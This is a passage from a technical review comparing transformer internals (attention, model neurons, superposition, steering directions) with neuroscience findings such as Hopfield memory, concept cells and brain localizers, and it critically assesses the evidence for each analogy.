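If we replace h with Rh, W₁ with W₁Rᵀ, W₂ with RW₂ and b₂ with Rb₂, and adjust the embeddings, the attention matrices and the final matrix to match, the model makes the same predictions for every text. (The rescaling step between layers needs some extra bookkeeping. In models such as Llama 3 it divides the stream by a measure of its length, which a rotation preserves, and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, which we can first merge into the next matrix.)

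Both coordinates now respond to plural nouns, so there is no longer a single "plural unit". The plural direction is still present, as (5, 0) in one version and (3, 4) in the other, and the model neuron detects it equally well in both.

The same trick fails for model neurons. Suppose two of them have totals of 5 and −5. ReLU turns these into (5, 0). If we first rotate the totals to (7, 1), ReLU leaves them unchanged because both are positive, and rotating back gives (5, −5). The results differ because ReLU acts on each number separately, while a rotation mixes them. With ReLU, we can reorder the model neurons, or double one's input and halve its output, without changing the result, but we cannot mix them.

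A model neuron resembles a biological neuron in this respect. A cell fires when its own voltage crosses a threshold, so rotating the activity of a population of cells would also change what they compute. But a model neuron need not represent a single property, since a network may use superposition, storing more properties than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions.

A claim about individual coordinates of the stream needs further argument. One possible argument is that Adam, the most common training algorithm, adjusts its step size separately for each weight, so training does not treat all rotations alike and might give some coordinates a special role. A researcher can test this by rotating the recorded stream at random and repeating the analysis. If the rotated coordinates are just as selective as the original ones, the finding is about the stream as a whole, and calling its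 coordinates "cells" adds nothing to the finding.

### Attention as memory retrieval

Pairing a model's neurons with biological cells leaves attention without a counterpart. A survey of neuroscience and artificial intelligence by Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025) lists attention among the innovations that mirror biological processes such as "cortical mechanisms", but this claim is too vague to test. Other researchers have specified exact correspondences, and the best known is with a model of memory.

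In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a network of simple on-off elements that stores patterns in the strengths of its connections. Given a damaged pattern, the network changes its elements step by step, lowering a quantity called the energy, until it settles on a stored pattern that resembles the damaged one. Such a network stores few patterns, roughly 0.14 per element if small errors are acceptable. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, extended a newer version with much greater capacity to patterns made of any real numbers. For stored patterns x₁ to x_N and a current state ξ, its energy is

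E = −(1/β) log Σᵢ exp(β xᵢ·ξ) + ½ ξ·ξ + constant

The slope of E is zero when ξ equals a certain weighted average of the stored patterns, and the update rule moves ξ to that average:

ξ_new = Σᵢ pᵢ xᵢ, where pᵢ = exp(β xᵢ·ξ) / Σⱼ exp(β xⱼ·ξ)

This is the calculation in an attention head. The state ξ is the query, the stored patterns are both the keys and the values, and the pᵢ are the proportions that add up to one. The number β controls how strongly the best match dominates. In transformers, β is 1/√D, where D is the number of entries in the query.

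Suppose the memory contains A = (1, 1, −1, −1), B = (1, −1, 1, −1) and C = (1, −1, −1, 1), and the query is A with its second half erased, (1, 1, 0, 0). The dot products of the query with A, B and C are 2, 0 and 0. With β = 3, the proportions are 0.995, 0.002 and 0.002, and the new state is (1, 0.99, −0.995, −0.995), so one update restores the missing half almost perfectly. With β = 0.5, the transformer's setting for vectors with four entries, the proportions are 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21, and the result is (1, 0.15, −0.58, −0.58), a blend of all three patterns. Repeating the update would move the state further from A, to the average of the three. A trained transformer can still retrieve a single pattern, because training can increase the magnitude of the queries and keys, which has the same effect as raising β.

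Ramsauer and colleagues proved that the energy converges under repeated updates, and that one update retrieves a pattern with a very small error if the pattern is different enough from the others. They also proved that the number of random patterns the network can store grows exponentially with the patterns' length. The guaranteed number can still be small, though. In one of their examples, with patterns of length 20 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure, it is only about seven.

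The Hopfield update matches attention exactly only for a single head whose matrices leave their inputs unchanged, as *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) explains. Real heads compute keys and values with different learned matrices, so a head can match on one property and return another. Its output is then no longer a repaired version of its query, and the proof of convergence no longer applies. Masumura and Taki (2025) acknowledge the same problem for their own, more general version in *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer*.

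Masumura and Taki's paper is also a good test of whether the Hopfield comparison can suggest useful designs. The usual derivation assumes that the memory network's hidden elements settle instantly. They dropped this assumption, which gives the transformer a running average of attention scores that passes from layer to layer. They trained GPT-2 Small from scratch on Wikipedia text with and without the change. The change lowered perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, from 22.87 to 20.70 without adding parameters. The gain was much smaller in a model built like Meta's LLaMA (14.49 to 14.29), and the smallest vision transformer they trained did slightly worse on one of its two image tests.

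In this correspondence, the counterpart of a synapse is part of the transformer's temporary activity, whereas the obvious pairing matches a synapse to a trained weight. A Hopfield network stores memories in its connection strengths. In the translation that Masumura and Taki use, those strengths become the keys and values, which a transformer computes anew for each text, and each hidden element corresponds to one token.

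Ramsauer and colleagues also examined trained models. For each head in BERT, they counted how many tokens accounted for 90 per cent of the attention. Many heads in the early layers spread their attention over more than half of the tokens, while the middle layers often had heads that concentrated on a few. Most heads averaged over several patterns rather than recalling one. This is direct evidence about BERT, but it came from the attention proportions themselves, which can be measured without any reference to Hopfield networks.

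### Grid cells and the hippocampus

The hippocampus is a brain structure important for memory and navigation. Some of its cells, called place cells, fire when an animal is in a particular spot. Grid cells, in a neighbouring region, fire at many spots that form a regular triangular pattern. *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation* (Whittington, Warren and Behrens, 2021) compares a transformer with an existing model of how these regions work together.

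They first altered the transformer so that its queries and keys came only from a code for position, and its values only from what was observed there. The position code was also recurrent, meaning each movement updated the previous code to produce the next. The altered transformer developed units with grid-like and place-like responses when it was trained to predict what it would observe as it moved around.

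The mathematical part of the comparison concerns retrieval. The hippocampal model stores each experience by strengthening connections between units that are active together, and it recalls an experience by passing a cue through those connections. With kᵢ for the code of a past position and vᵢ for what was observed there, recall amounts to

retrieved = Σᵢ (q·kᵢ) vᵢ

This is attention without the softmax, the step that turns scores into proportions. Whittington and colleagues base their argument on this relationship, and explicitly do not use the fact that both brains and transformers develop similar cells to argue that the two resemble each other. That caution is justified because, as they note, other artificial networks loosely based on the brain had already reproduced its firing patterns. Grid-like units are therefore weak evidence for attention in particular.

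Quanta Magazine's popular article *How Transformers Seem to Mimic Parts of the Brain* went further, describing the hippocampus as basically a transformer "in disguise". But the researchers had only related a modified transformer to a *model* of the hippocampus. In the same article, Behrens said he doubted that transformers would turn out to be how we think about language in the brain. Their result is also not about ordinary language models, whose position codes do not track movement through a space. *The Giant Hippocampus*, a 2026 essay, makes a more modest comparison. It likens attention to the hippocampus's retrieval of related memories and calls the analogy functional, "not anatomical". Read that way, the analogy gives no reason to expect a transformer to have units that behave like place cells.

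### Building attention out of cells

Softmax attention is hard to map onto brain tissue because it compares a query with every earlier token and then divides by the total of all the scores. The earlier tokens are no longer present when the query arrives, and no single synapse has access to the total. Kozachkov, Kastanenka and Krotov (2023), in *Building transformers from neurons and astrocytes*, propose that astrocytes supply the total. Astrocytes wrap around synapses, and one human astrocyte can cover 270,000 to 2 million of them.

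Their circuit alternates between writing and reading. While it writes, each token activates a hidden layer of cells, and connections from that layer to the output layer strengthen according to how active the cells at both ends are (Hebbian learning). These connections come to hold a combined record of all the keys and values. At the same time, the connections from the hidden cells to the astrocyte add up the keys alone. When the circuit reads, a query passes through both sets of connections, and the output is

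output = Σᵢ [φ(kᵢ)·φ(q)] vᵢ / Σⱼ φ(kⱼ)·φ(q)

Here φ is the response of the hidden layer. The connections between cells compute the numerator, and the astrocyte computes the denominator and weakens the synapses in proportion to it. With a suitable φ, the product φ(k)·φ(q) approximates exp(k·q), so the whole expression approximates softmax attention.

Kozachkov and colleagues showed mathematically that the approximation works and checked it in simulations. The circuit's output closely matched a transformer block's once the hidden layer was 5 to 10 times as wide as the token embeddings. They also copied weights from the first block of ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, and ran the first 200 words of their own abstract through the circuit. With 100,000 hidden cells, the simulated astrocyte's activity closely followed the totals that ALBERT calculates.

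Brains could compute attention this way if several assumptions hold. Calcium levels must even out across an astrocyte's many contacts, some signal must switch the whole circuit between writing and reading, and the connections from neurons to astrocytes must change quickly. When the paper appeared, nobody had observed these connections changing in under a second, though Kozachkov and colleagues suggest that current imaging may be too slow to catch it. They also describe a version without astrocytes, in which an inhibitory cell does the division, but neuroscientists disagree about whether inhibition can divide in the required way.

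To test whether brains actually compute attention this way, they propose training an animal and a transformer on the same memory task and then silencing astrocytes in the animal's hippocampus. If the animal's brain activity still resembled the transformer's just as closely, that would be evidence against the hypothesis. If the resemblance weakened, there could still be other explanations. The experiment also needs a way to switch astrocytes off selectively and reversibly, which was not yet practical. In a later model, *Neuron–astrocyte associative memory*, one setting of the connections within the astrocyte approximates self-attention, and gradually changing that setting turns the same network into a different kind of memory, so evidence that astrocytes matter for recall would not show which of the two an animal was using.

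Ellwood (2024), in *Short-term Hebbian learning can implement transformer-like attention*, does without astrocytes and relies on spike timing. Keys and queries are trains of spikes. When the spikes arriving along an axon match those of the receiving cell, the synapse between them becomes much stronger for a short time, and the axon takes control of the cell. Each comparison takes place in a single dendritic spine, so one cell can compare a query with hundreds of keys. Ellwood makes a case that cells could carry out an "attention-like" computation, given synapses that strengthen fast enough and then recover. The mechanism depends on synchrony, which transformers lack, so it would be a mistake to look for its parts inside one. (The Dragon Hatchling, a recent language-model architecture, does build short-lived synaptic changes into its design.)

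More recent proposals place attention elsewhere in the brain. *Multihead self-attention in cortico-thalamic circuits* (2025) assigns the sequence of tokens to the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that exchanges signals with the cortex, and treats each attention head as something like a cortical area. It also derives rules by which synapses could learn the necessary weights. *Pyramidal Columns Acting as Attention Heads* (2026) examines whether groups of cortical circuits could play the role of a head without reproducing its matrix operations. Dropping that requirement makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy and harder to refute, because many circuits route signals selectively according to context. Both papers are theoretical. They propose ways a brain could compute attention but provide no recordings of one doing so.

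These proposals cannot all describe the same piece of tissue. In one, an attention head corresponds to a patch of synapses wrapped by an astrocyte, and in another it corresponds to a cortical area. Ellwood represents keys as spike trains, while Kozachkov and colleagues store them in connection strengths. Kozachkov and colleagues accept that different brain areas might use different circuits. But if biology could implement the same equation in so many ways, knowing that a transformer uses that equation tells us little about which cells to compare it with.

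The constructions give even less information about what a transformer learns. Kozachkov and colleagues stress that their circuit can approximate *any* transformer, which is a strength if the aim is to explain why astrocytes are so common in the brain. But the circuit can therefore approximate a transformer whether its weights are random or trained, and whether it handles translation and arithmetic separately or uses the same directions for both.

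## Model neurons that respond to a single concept

Researchers have to examine a trained transformer to find out what it has learned. Some model neurons respond mainly to one person, place or idea, and researchers often compare them with concept cells in the human brain, which respond to one person or thing in many different forms. A model neuron that represented a concept wherever the concept came up would be an obvious way to share information between tasks.

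### Concept cells in the human brain

Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded from neurons in eight people with epilepsy. Surgeons had placed electrodes in each patient's medial temporal lobe, a region deep in the brain that includes the hippocampus, to find where the seizures began. The patients looked at an average of 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects. The researchers then showed them three to eight different pictures of each person or thing that had made neurons fire.

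One cell in the hippocampus fired for all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own, and hardly at all for the other pictures the patient saw. A cell in another patient fired for photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, and her written name. A third recording showed responses to the Sydney Opera House, the words "Sydney Opera" and the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the opera house.

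Responses like these were rare. Of the 993 recordings, 343 came from single cells and the rest from small groups of cells whose spikes the researchers could not tell apart. Only 132 recordings showed a clear response to any picture. Of these, 51 showed responses to different pictures of the same subject, and eight showed responses to both pictures of a subject and its written name.

None of this shows that a cell responds to only one concept. Suppose, for illustration, that a patient knows 10,000 people, places and things, and each cell responds to exactly one. A set of 94 pictures would then trigger fewer than one cell in a hundred, yet 13 per cent of the recordings showed a response. Part of the gap may arise because many recordings combined several cells and some pictures were chosen to suit the patient. But Quian Quiroga and colleagues also found effective pictures so quickly that they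 thought each cell might represent more than one class of images. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* reports that the Aniston cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*.

Newer recordings have the same limit. Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, made 1,415 recordings in 17 patients who learned a short story built from pictures. Of these, 314 responded to exactly one picture, and 86 of those also responded to its written name. They excluded 25 that responded to several pictures, and they note that any cell that did not respond might have responded to a concept they did not show. In the hippocampus and amygdala, the concept cells also became more active while patients recalled the matching part of the story, before its picture appeared.

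A "grandmother cell" is an imagined cell that represents a concept, such as one's grandmother, on its own. The term dates from the 1960s. *The Value of Failure in Science* recounts that Quian Quiroga does not think he found such cells. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* describes the alternative, sparse coding, in which a small group of cells represents each concept.

These recordings also show when cells fire, but not what a person would lose without them. Quian Quiroga and colleagues point out that people who have lost parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides can generally still perceive pictures, and suggest that the cells help form long-term memories. The argument that a model must contain such units because brains need them to see what is in a picture therefore rests on a doubtful premise.

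### Multimodal neurons in CLIP

The best-known artificial counterpart is in CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found a neuron in CLIP that responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and an image of the word "spider". They called such neurons multimodal and compared them directly with the Halle Berry cell.

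Goh and colleagues warned that the term "concept neurons" might lead people to overinterpret their findings, and preferred to think of each neuron as responding to a topic. The Spider-Man neuron also responds to ordinary spiders, and one for Donald Trump also responds, more weakly, to Mike Pence. Most of the people CLIP recognises have no neuron of their own, and CLIP represents them with a combination of neurons. Of 50 neurons sampled from one layer, Goh and colleagues judged 76 per cent interpretable, while another 18 per cent responded to several separate things.

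In its announcement of the work, OpenAI reported that CLIP can often identify San Francisco in a photograph, and sometimes the neighbourhood, but that the researchers could not find a "San Francisco" neuron. They guessed that the model might store this information as a direction, which a search of single neurons would miss.

These CLIP results come from the convolutional network that processes its images by sliding small filters across them, not from a transformer. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* later described similar cases in GPT-J, a language model trained only on text. The researchers fed it images through a separate vision network and one added layer. One model neuron was most active for parts of images that contained water, and it made words such as "swim" and "fishes" more likely.

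### Knowledge neurons

Whereas the CLIP research began with what makes an artificial neuron respond, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for model neurons that affect an answer. They gave BERT sentences with a gap, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", and scored each model neuron by

score = w̄ ∫₀¹ (∂P(αw̄)/∂w) dα

Here w̄ is the model neuron's normal activation and P is the probability of the right answer, "Dublin". The calculation raises the activation from zero to its normal value in small steps and adds up the effect on P. If only this model neuron changes, the total is P(w̄) − P(0), the drop in P from setting the activation to zero. Dai and colleagues kept the model neurons that scored highly for many wordings of the same fact and called them knowledge neurons.

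Dai and colleagues found about four such model neurons per fact, mostly in the last layers. Setting them to zero reduced the probability of the right answer by an average of 29 per cent, and doubling their activations increased it by 31 per cent. They had used the score to select model neurons for this kind of effect, so these changes are less impressive than they sound. The comparison group is more informative, because its model neurons were chosen for being highly active and had almost no effect, with a fall of 1.5 per cent. So even strong, consistent activity during a task is poor evidence that a model neuron matters to it.

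In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) questioned whether knowledge neurons hold knowledge. They used the same method on grammar and found that in BERT, "this" and "that" shared one high-scoring model neuron, and "these" and "those" shared another. Suppressing these neurons shifted probabilities but seldom changed which word the model preferred. Niu and colleagues also tested ROME, a related method that edits a fact by rewriting feed-forward weights. An edit to Canada's capital should also change the answer to a question that names the city and asks for the country, and an edit about toothache should also apply to "tooth pain". ROME failed both kinds of test. Niu and colleagues concluded that the feed-forward layers store patterns in how words appear together, and that calling these patterns knowledge is "at best, an oversimplification".

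*Darkness Visible* (2026) reports a more damaging result. The researchers applied the method to 20 prompts at one layer and took the 20 highest-scoring model neurons for each. Eight model neurons made the list for at least 16 of the prompts, although the answers ranged from "Berlin" to "Jupiter". Setting each prompt's top 20 to zero *raised* the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average. The researchers' explanation is that these model neurons push the model towards common function words, so they can affect the answer without storing it. Dai and colleagues filtered their candidates across many wordings of a fact, which may account for some of the difference in results, but a high score alone still cannot identify where a model stores a fact.

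In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for model neurons that respond to a single concept. They searched for "entity cells" in Qwen2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba. For each of 200 well-known people and places, they ran varied prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump" and looked for the model neuron with the strongest and steadiest response at the end of the name. For 99 per cent of the names, that neuron was in the first six layers. For Barack Obama, it was the same neuron across most misspellings and variants of his name.

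Yona and colleagues then multiplied the Obama cell's activation by −3. The model's score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1 to 0.12, while its score for Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 cells, 131 passed this kind of test. Silencing a model neuron would only stop it from adding its column of W₂ to the stream, but multiplying its activation by −3 subtracts three times its usual contribution. Some of the drop in recall may come from that subtraction, so the test does not show how far recall would fall if the cell were only silenced.

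Their other experiment avoids this problem. They replaced a name with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and gave the X an average of the activity that names produce. When they also switched on the right entity cell, a correct answer was among the model's five most likely next tokens for 63 per cent of 109 questions. The figure was only 2 per cent when they left the cell off or switched on a cell for somebody else. They chose the strength of the intervention separately for each name, which may inflate the result, and the effects were weaker in the six other models they tried. Still, the intervention is evidence of a modest form of sharing, because one model neuron gave access to more than one kind of fact about the same person.

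### Superposition and mixed selectivity

A network can store more properties than it has units by representing them as overlapping directions. This is called superposition, and it may explain why some concepts have their own model neuron and many do not. Researchers at Anthropic demonstrated superposition in very small networks in 2022.

Suppose a model must record whether a text is about chess, tides or baking in a stream with only two coordinates. It can use three directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for chess, (−0.5, 0.87) for tides and (−0.5, −0.87) for baking. To read a topic, a later layer takes the dot product of the stream and that topic's direction, then applies ReLU.

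| Text is about | Stream | Chess | Tides | Baking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tides | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Chess and tides | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When a text contains only one topic, the model reads it correctly, because the unwanted readings are all −0.5 and ReLU removes them. When two topics occur together, each is read at half strength, and when all three do, they cancel out completely. The arrangement is therefore useful only if the topics seldom occur together. If each appears independently in 1 per cent of texts, only about 1 per cent of the texts that contain any of them contain more than one. If each appears in half of all texts, that share rises to 57 per cent, and the model would do better to drop a topic.

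No coordinate in this example stands for tides. The second coordinate is 0.87 for tides and −0.87 for baking, so a researcher who recorded only that coordinate would find it active in both kinds of text. The two topics share it because there are more topics than coordinates, even though nothing the model has learned about tides helps it with baking. The same can happen among model neurons. This is a serious problem for the argument that units active in many tasks carry learning from one task to another, because a network with more concepts than neurons would have such units even if its tasks had nothing in common.

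Neuroscientists have a similar-looking idea called mixed selectivity, which means that a cell responds to a combination of task variables. In 2013, Rigotti and colleagues made an influential case for its usefulness, using recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys. The monkeys had to remember two pictures in order and report them in a way that depended on the task. Many cells responded to particular combinations of picture and task.

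To see why such cells might be useful, imagine that an animal should press a lever for picture A in task 1 and for picture B in task 2, but not otherwise. Let x be 1 for picture A and 0 for B, and let y be 1 for task 1 and 0 for task 2. The animal should press when x and y are equal. No weighted sum of x and y can separate those cases from the others. But if another cell is active only for picture A in task 1, so that its activity is xy, then

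1 − x − y + 2xy

is 1 when the animal should press and 0 when it should not. A cell downstream needs only to add up its inputs. With enough different combinations available, the same population can support many rules, and each new rule requires only new weights on the output. In Rigotti and colleagues' recordings, the activity contained fewer independent combinations on trials where the monkeys made mistakes.

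Superposition and mixed selectivity both imply that a label such as "the tides neuron" can mislead, and that researchers should look at many units together. Superposition happens because a network has more properties to represent than units, and the mixing is a drawback, whereas the mixing in mixed selectivity is useful in itself and can occur even when a brain has far more cells than the task has variables.

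The two explanations for mixing lead to different predictions. If a shortage of units causes it, widening a layer should produce more units that respond to one thing. Properties that share a unit should rarely occur together, and the model should make more errors when they do. If mixing serves to combine variables, it should persist in a wide layer and involve variables that regularly occur together, as a picture and a task do in every trial. A transformer can do both, because ReLU with a suitable bias makes a model neuron respond only when two inputs are both present. Finding a model neuron that responds to several things is therefore not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

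### From model neurons to directions

If the model's properties lie along directions, researchers need a way to find directions without knowing in advance what they stand for. The sparse autoencoder is a small network that they train for this purpose on a model's recorded activity. For each activity vector h, it calculates a long list of non-negative strengths fᵢ, usually many more than h has coordinates, and tries to rebuild h from them:

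ĥ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

Training adjusts the directions dᵢ, and the weights that produce the strengths, to reduce

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the copy. The second penalises using many directions at once, and λ sets the balance between them. In the three-topic example, most activity lies along three lines in a plane. An autoencoder with three directions can rebuild nearly all of this activity using one direction at a time, so training tends to find the chess, tides and baking directions, even though no coordinate matches tides or baking.

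A famous result of this method is Anthropic's "Golden Gate Bridge feature". Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, list it with earlier "cat neurons" and "gender neurons" as a parallel to concept cells. But the feature is a direction to which many units contribute. Researchers can use an electrode to find a cell that responds to the Sydney Opera House, but they have to train a second network to find the bridge direction. Serre and Pavlick add that many of a model's computations are better understood as distributed over many units.

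The directions this method finds can change with λ and the length of the list, both of which the researcher chooses. ĥ never matches h exactly, and finding a sparse list of directions does not prove that superposition made the units look mixed. Like an easily probed property, a direction that corresponds to a clear concept may have little effect on the model's output.

By 2026 researchers had not settled on one kind of model component to study. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) describes both sparse autoencoders and a continuing search for individual model neurons, including some whose activity affects how often a model makes things up. Yona and colleagues returned to single model neurons and found usable ones, at least for famous names in one model. Others find directions by subtracting one average activation from another, a method that needs no second network, though researchers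 must choose a concept first.

### An audit of 17 models

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, tested four claims that language models resemble brains, and used such averages for one of them, the claim that concepts have directions that can steer a model's output. They examined 17 models from five families, with between 0.6 and 72 billion parameters, and applied four controls:

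1. They chose model neurons, directions and settings on one part of the data and scored them on another.
2. They made interventions comparable between models. The stream's vectors are longer in some models than in others, so adding a vector of fixed length is a larger disturbance in some models. They instead changed h to h + c‖h‖d, where d has length one, so the push is always the same fraction c of the stream's length.
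3. They required an effect to be specific. Adding a "Paris" direction had to make words about Paris more likely relative to words about Tokyo, adding a "Tokyo" direction had to do the reverse, and random directions had to do neither.
4. They compared every score with what shuffled labels or made-up concepts produce, and calculated its margin of error.

The first control had a dramatic effect on single model neurons. A common measure of selectivity is d′ (pronounced "d prime"), the difference between a model neuron's average activation for a concept and for everything else, divided by its typical spread:

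d′ = (μ_concept − μ_other) / √[(σ²_concept + σ²_other) / 2]

In one representative model, the most selective model neurons had a d′ of about 6 on the sentences Wu and colleagues had used to choose them, but only about 2 on new sentences. If the activations follow two bell curves of equal width, a threshold halfway between the averages misclassifies about one sentence in 740 when d′ is 6 and about one in six when d′ is 2. For several concepts, the score on new sentences was lower than the scores for made-up concepts.

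We should expect a drop like this when someone picks the highest-scoring neuron from a very large number. Llama-3-8B has 458,752 model neurons. If a test includes only a handful of sentences about Paris, some neurons will respond to exactly those sentences by chance, and a search for the highest score will find them. Neuroscientists face the same problem on a smaller scale, which is one reason Quian Quiroga and colleagues chose the subjects of their pictures in one session and tested responses to them in another.

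Wu and colleagues also tried to make models write about a given concept. Fixing the activation of one highly selective model neuron made the text worse without bringing in the concept. Adding a direction spread over many units worked in models of every size. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding a moderate amount of the Paris direction turned a story about a woman drinking coffee by a window into one with a view of the Eiffel Tower. Adding more made the model write "Parisian" over and over.

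The experiments tested model neurons in different contexts, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the entity cells of Yona and colleagues. Yona and colleagues activated theirs at a placeholder that already looked like a name, in a question that needed one. Wu and colleagues intervened in neutral text that gave the model no reason to mention Paris. One model neuron may be enough to determine which person a question is about, but not enough to change the subject of a text.

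Without the second and third controls, steering appeared to become more effective as models grew, which a researcher might have reported as a new ability of large models. But across the Qwen3 family, the same nominal push displaced the residual stream by 12 to 27 per cent of its length. When the pushes were comparable and the layer and strength were chosen on separate concepts, the trend from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters was no longer statistically significant, though the margin of error still allows for a moderate increase.

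The claim about numbers depended on how the researchers selected model neurons. Biologists have described cells with a bell-shaped response, which are most active for a particular number and less active for those on either side. Wu and colleagues showed the models the numbers from 1 to 40. When they ranked model neurons by linear correlation with the number, the best ones all rose or fell steadily. This ranking could hardly have found bell-shaped responses, because a model neuron that peaks at 20 and falls away equally on both sides has a correlation close to zero. When they ranked by how well a curve fitted, they found bell-shaped model neurons in every model. Their share of the top 30 ranged from zero in several Qwen models to 43 per cent in one Llama model.

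In the Llama, Phi and Mistral families, many of these model neurons with bell-shaped response curves responded similarly to "17" and "seventeen", with average correlations of about 0.6 to 0.7. Randomly chosen model neurons had correlations between 0.3 and 0.5, so some of the agreement was unrelated to number selectivity. The difference is reasonable evidence that the number-selective neurons respond to quantity and not merely to digits.

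The audit's third claim concerned languages. Neurologists speak of a double dissociation when one injury impairs ability A more than B and another impairs B more than A. Wu and colleagues ranked model neurons by their estimated influence on predictions in Chinese or English, ablated the top ones and measured the damage in both languages. Ablating the Chinese set harmed Chinese more than English in all 17 models. Ablating the English set harmed English significantly more in only five. They then repeated the test on nine models, this time ranking model neurons by how strongly they responded to each language. Now the Chinese effect was significant in seven of the nine and the English effect also in seven. Some model neurons do matter more to one language, but which language appears to have its own set depends on the ranking. (How much languages overlap inside a model is a separate question.)

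Only the fourth claim remained unchanged. In every model, a probe could estimate a city's latitude and longitude from the activity at the city's name, accounting for 43 to 68 per cent of the variation. After the researchers shuffled the labels, it accounted for almost none. Wu and colleagues point out that this test involves no intervention and no choice of single model neurons, so it avoids most of the problems their controls correct. For the same reason, it is the least informative of the four about how a model works. The probe may be reading information that the model doesn't use to produce its answers.

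### Disabling grammar neurons

In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025) start from evidence that the brain processes nouns and verbs partly in different places, and argue that language models work in a similar way.

They gave Llama-3-8B thousands of unfinished sentences whose next word was clearly a noun, verb, adjective or adverb. They scored how much each model neuron contributed to the prediction, using a version of Dai and colleagues' method. In each layer they kept the neurons that most often scored highly for one of the four categories, then removed any that did so about equally often for all four. This left 5,228 model neurons, 1.1 per cent of the total. Some belonged to one category and others to several.

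Saki Norouzi and colleagues then disabled all of them, and the model's next word changed category 41.2 per cent of the time on average, compared with 3.6 per cent when they disabled the same number of randomly chosen model neurons in each layer.

| Original category | Selected model neurons disabled | Random model neurons disabled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adjective | 59.2% | 4.1% |
| Verb | 46.3% | 4.5% |
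| Adverb | 37% | 0.85% |
| Noun | 22.3% | 4.9% |

The difference is large and comes from an intervention, so the selected model neurons clearly affect what the model writes next. But the random group matches them only in number. The researchers selected model neurons that contribute a great deal to the prediction, whereas most random ones contribute little to any given prediction. Disabling thousands of influential model neurons might disrupt word choice in general, and a disrupted model will often produce a word from another category. A fairer control group would be model neurons that score just as highly but show no preference among the four categories.

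The experiment also lacks the specificity test that Wu and colleagues require. If some model neurons specialise in verbs, disabling only those should change verbs much more often than nouns, and disabling only the noun neurons should do the opposite. Saki Norouzi and colleagues disabled all the groups of neurons together, so we cannot tell from their figures whether either happens.

They offer a classifier as further evidence. From a list of the selected model neurons that had high scores for a sentence, it identified the next word's category 84 per cent of the time on average across layers, and 91 per cent in the last layer. Always guessing one of the two most common categories would be right about 42 per cent of the time. However, the scores measure each model neuron's contribution to the word that the model predicts, so the classifier's input depends on the answer it has to find. A classifier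 trained on the plain activations, which do not depend on the score, would better test whether those model neurons carry information about grammar.

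## Groups of model neurons compared with brain networks

Neuroscientists have a standard method for finding the parts of the brain that support a particular ability, and several teams have used it to look for similar groups of units in language models. The results matter for sharing between tasks because, if grammatical tasks rely on one group of units and arithmetic on another, a model may reuse what it has learned within each kind of task but not between them.

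### How localizers define brain networks

A functional localizer identifies a brain network by what it responds to rather than by its position. Researchers scan a person's brain while presenting two sets of stimuli that are as similar as possible, except that only one requires the ability of interest. The scanner measures blood oxygen, which changes with cell activity, in thousands of small cubes of tissue. Researchers keep the cubes that respond more strongly to the set requiring that ability. This excludes areas that respond equally to both sets, such as the visual areas, which respond as strongly to nonsense as to sentences and so aren't counted as part of the language network.

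| Network | Responds more to | Than to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language | Sentences | Lists of made-up words |
| Multiple demand | Hard problems, such as 18 + 5 | Easy ones, such as 4 + 2 |
| Theory of mind | Stories about someone's false belief | Stories about an outdated photograph, map or sign |
| Intuitive physics | Judging which way a tower of blocks will fall | Judging the colours of the blocks |

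The language network lies mostly in the left hemisphere and responds little to arithmetic or music. The best evidence that it is specialised is that people with damage confined to the network can lose much of their language and still do arithmetic, reason, and work out what other people believe. The multiple-demand network responds to difficulty in spatial, verbal and mathematical problems alike, so it is not specific to mathematics. The theory-of-mind contrast, between false beliefs and outdated photographs, is the subtlest because both misrepresent the world but only the belief involves a mind.

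Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, used this research to divide linguistic ability into formal competence, which covers grammar and word forms, and functional competence, which covers what people do with language, such as reasoning and recalling facts. They suggested that language models might improve at functional competence if they kept the two as separate as the brain does, though they did not claim that a model corresponds one-to-one to the language network. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, cite neuroscientists who think this account of the brain relies too heavily on brain scans, and others who doubt that formal and functional language use can be separated.

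### A "language network" in language models

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, gave ten models the stimuli that neuroscientists use for people: 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 made-up words. They recorded the residual stream after every block and calculated a score for each coordinate, called Welch's t:

t = (m_S − m_N) / √(s²_S/240 + s²_N/240)

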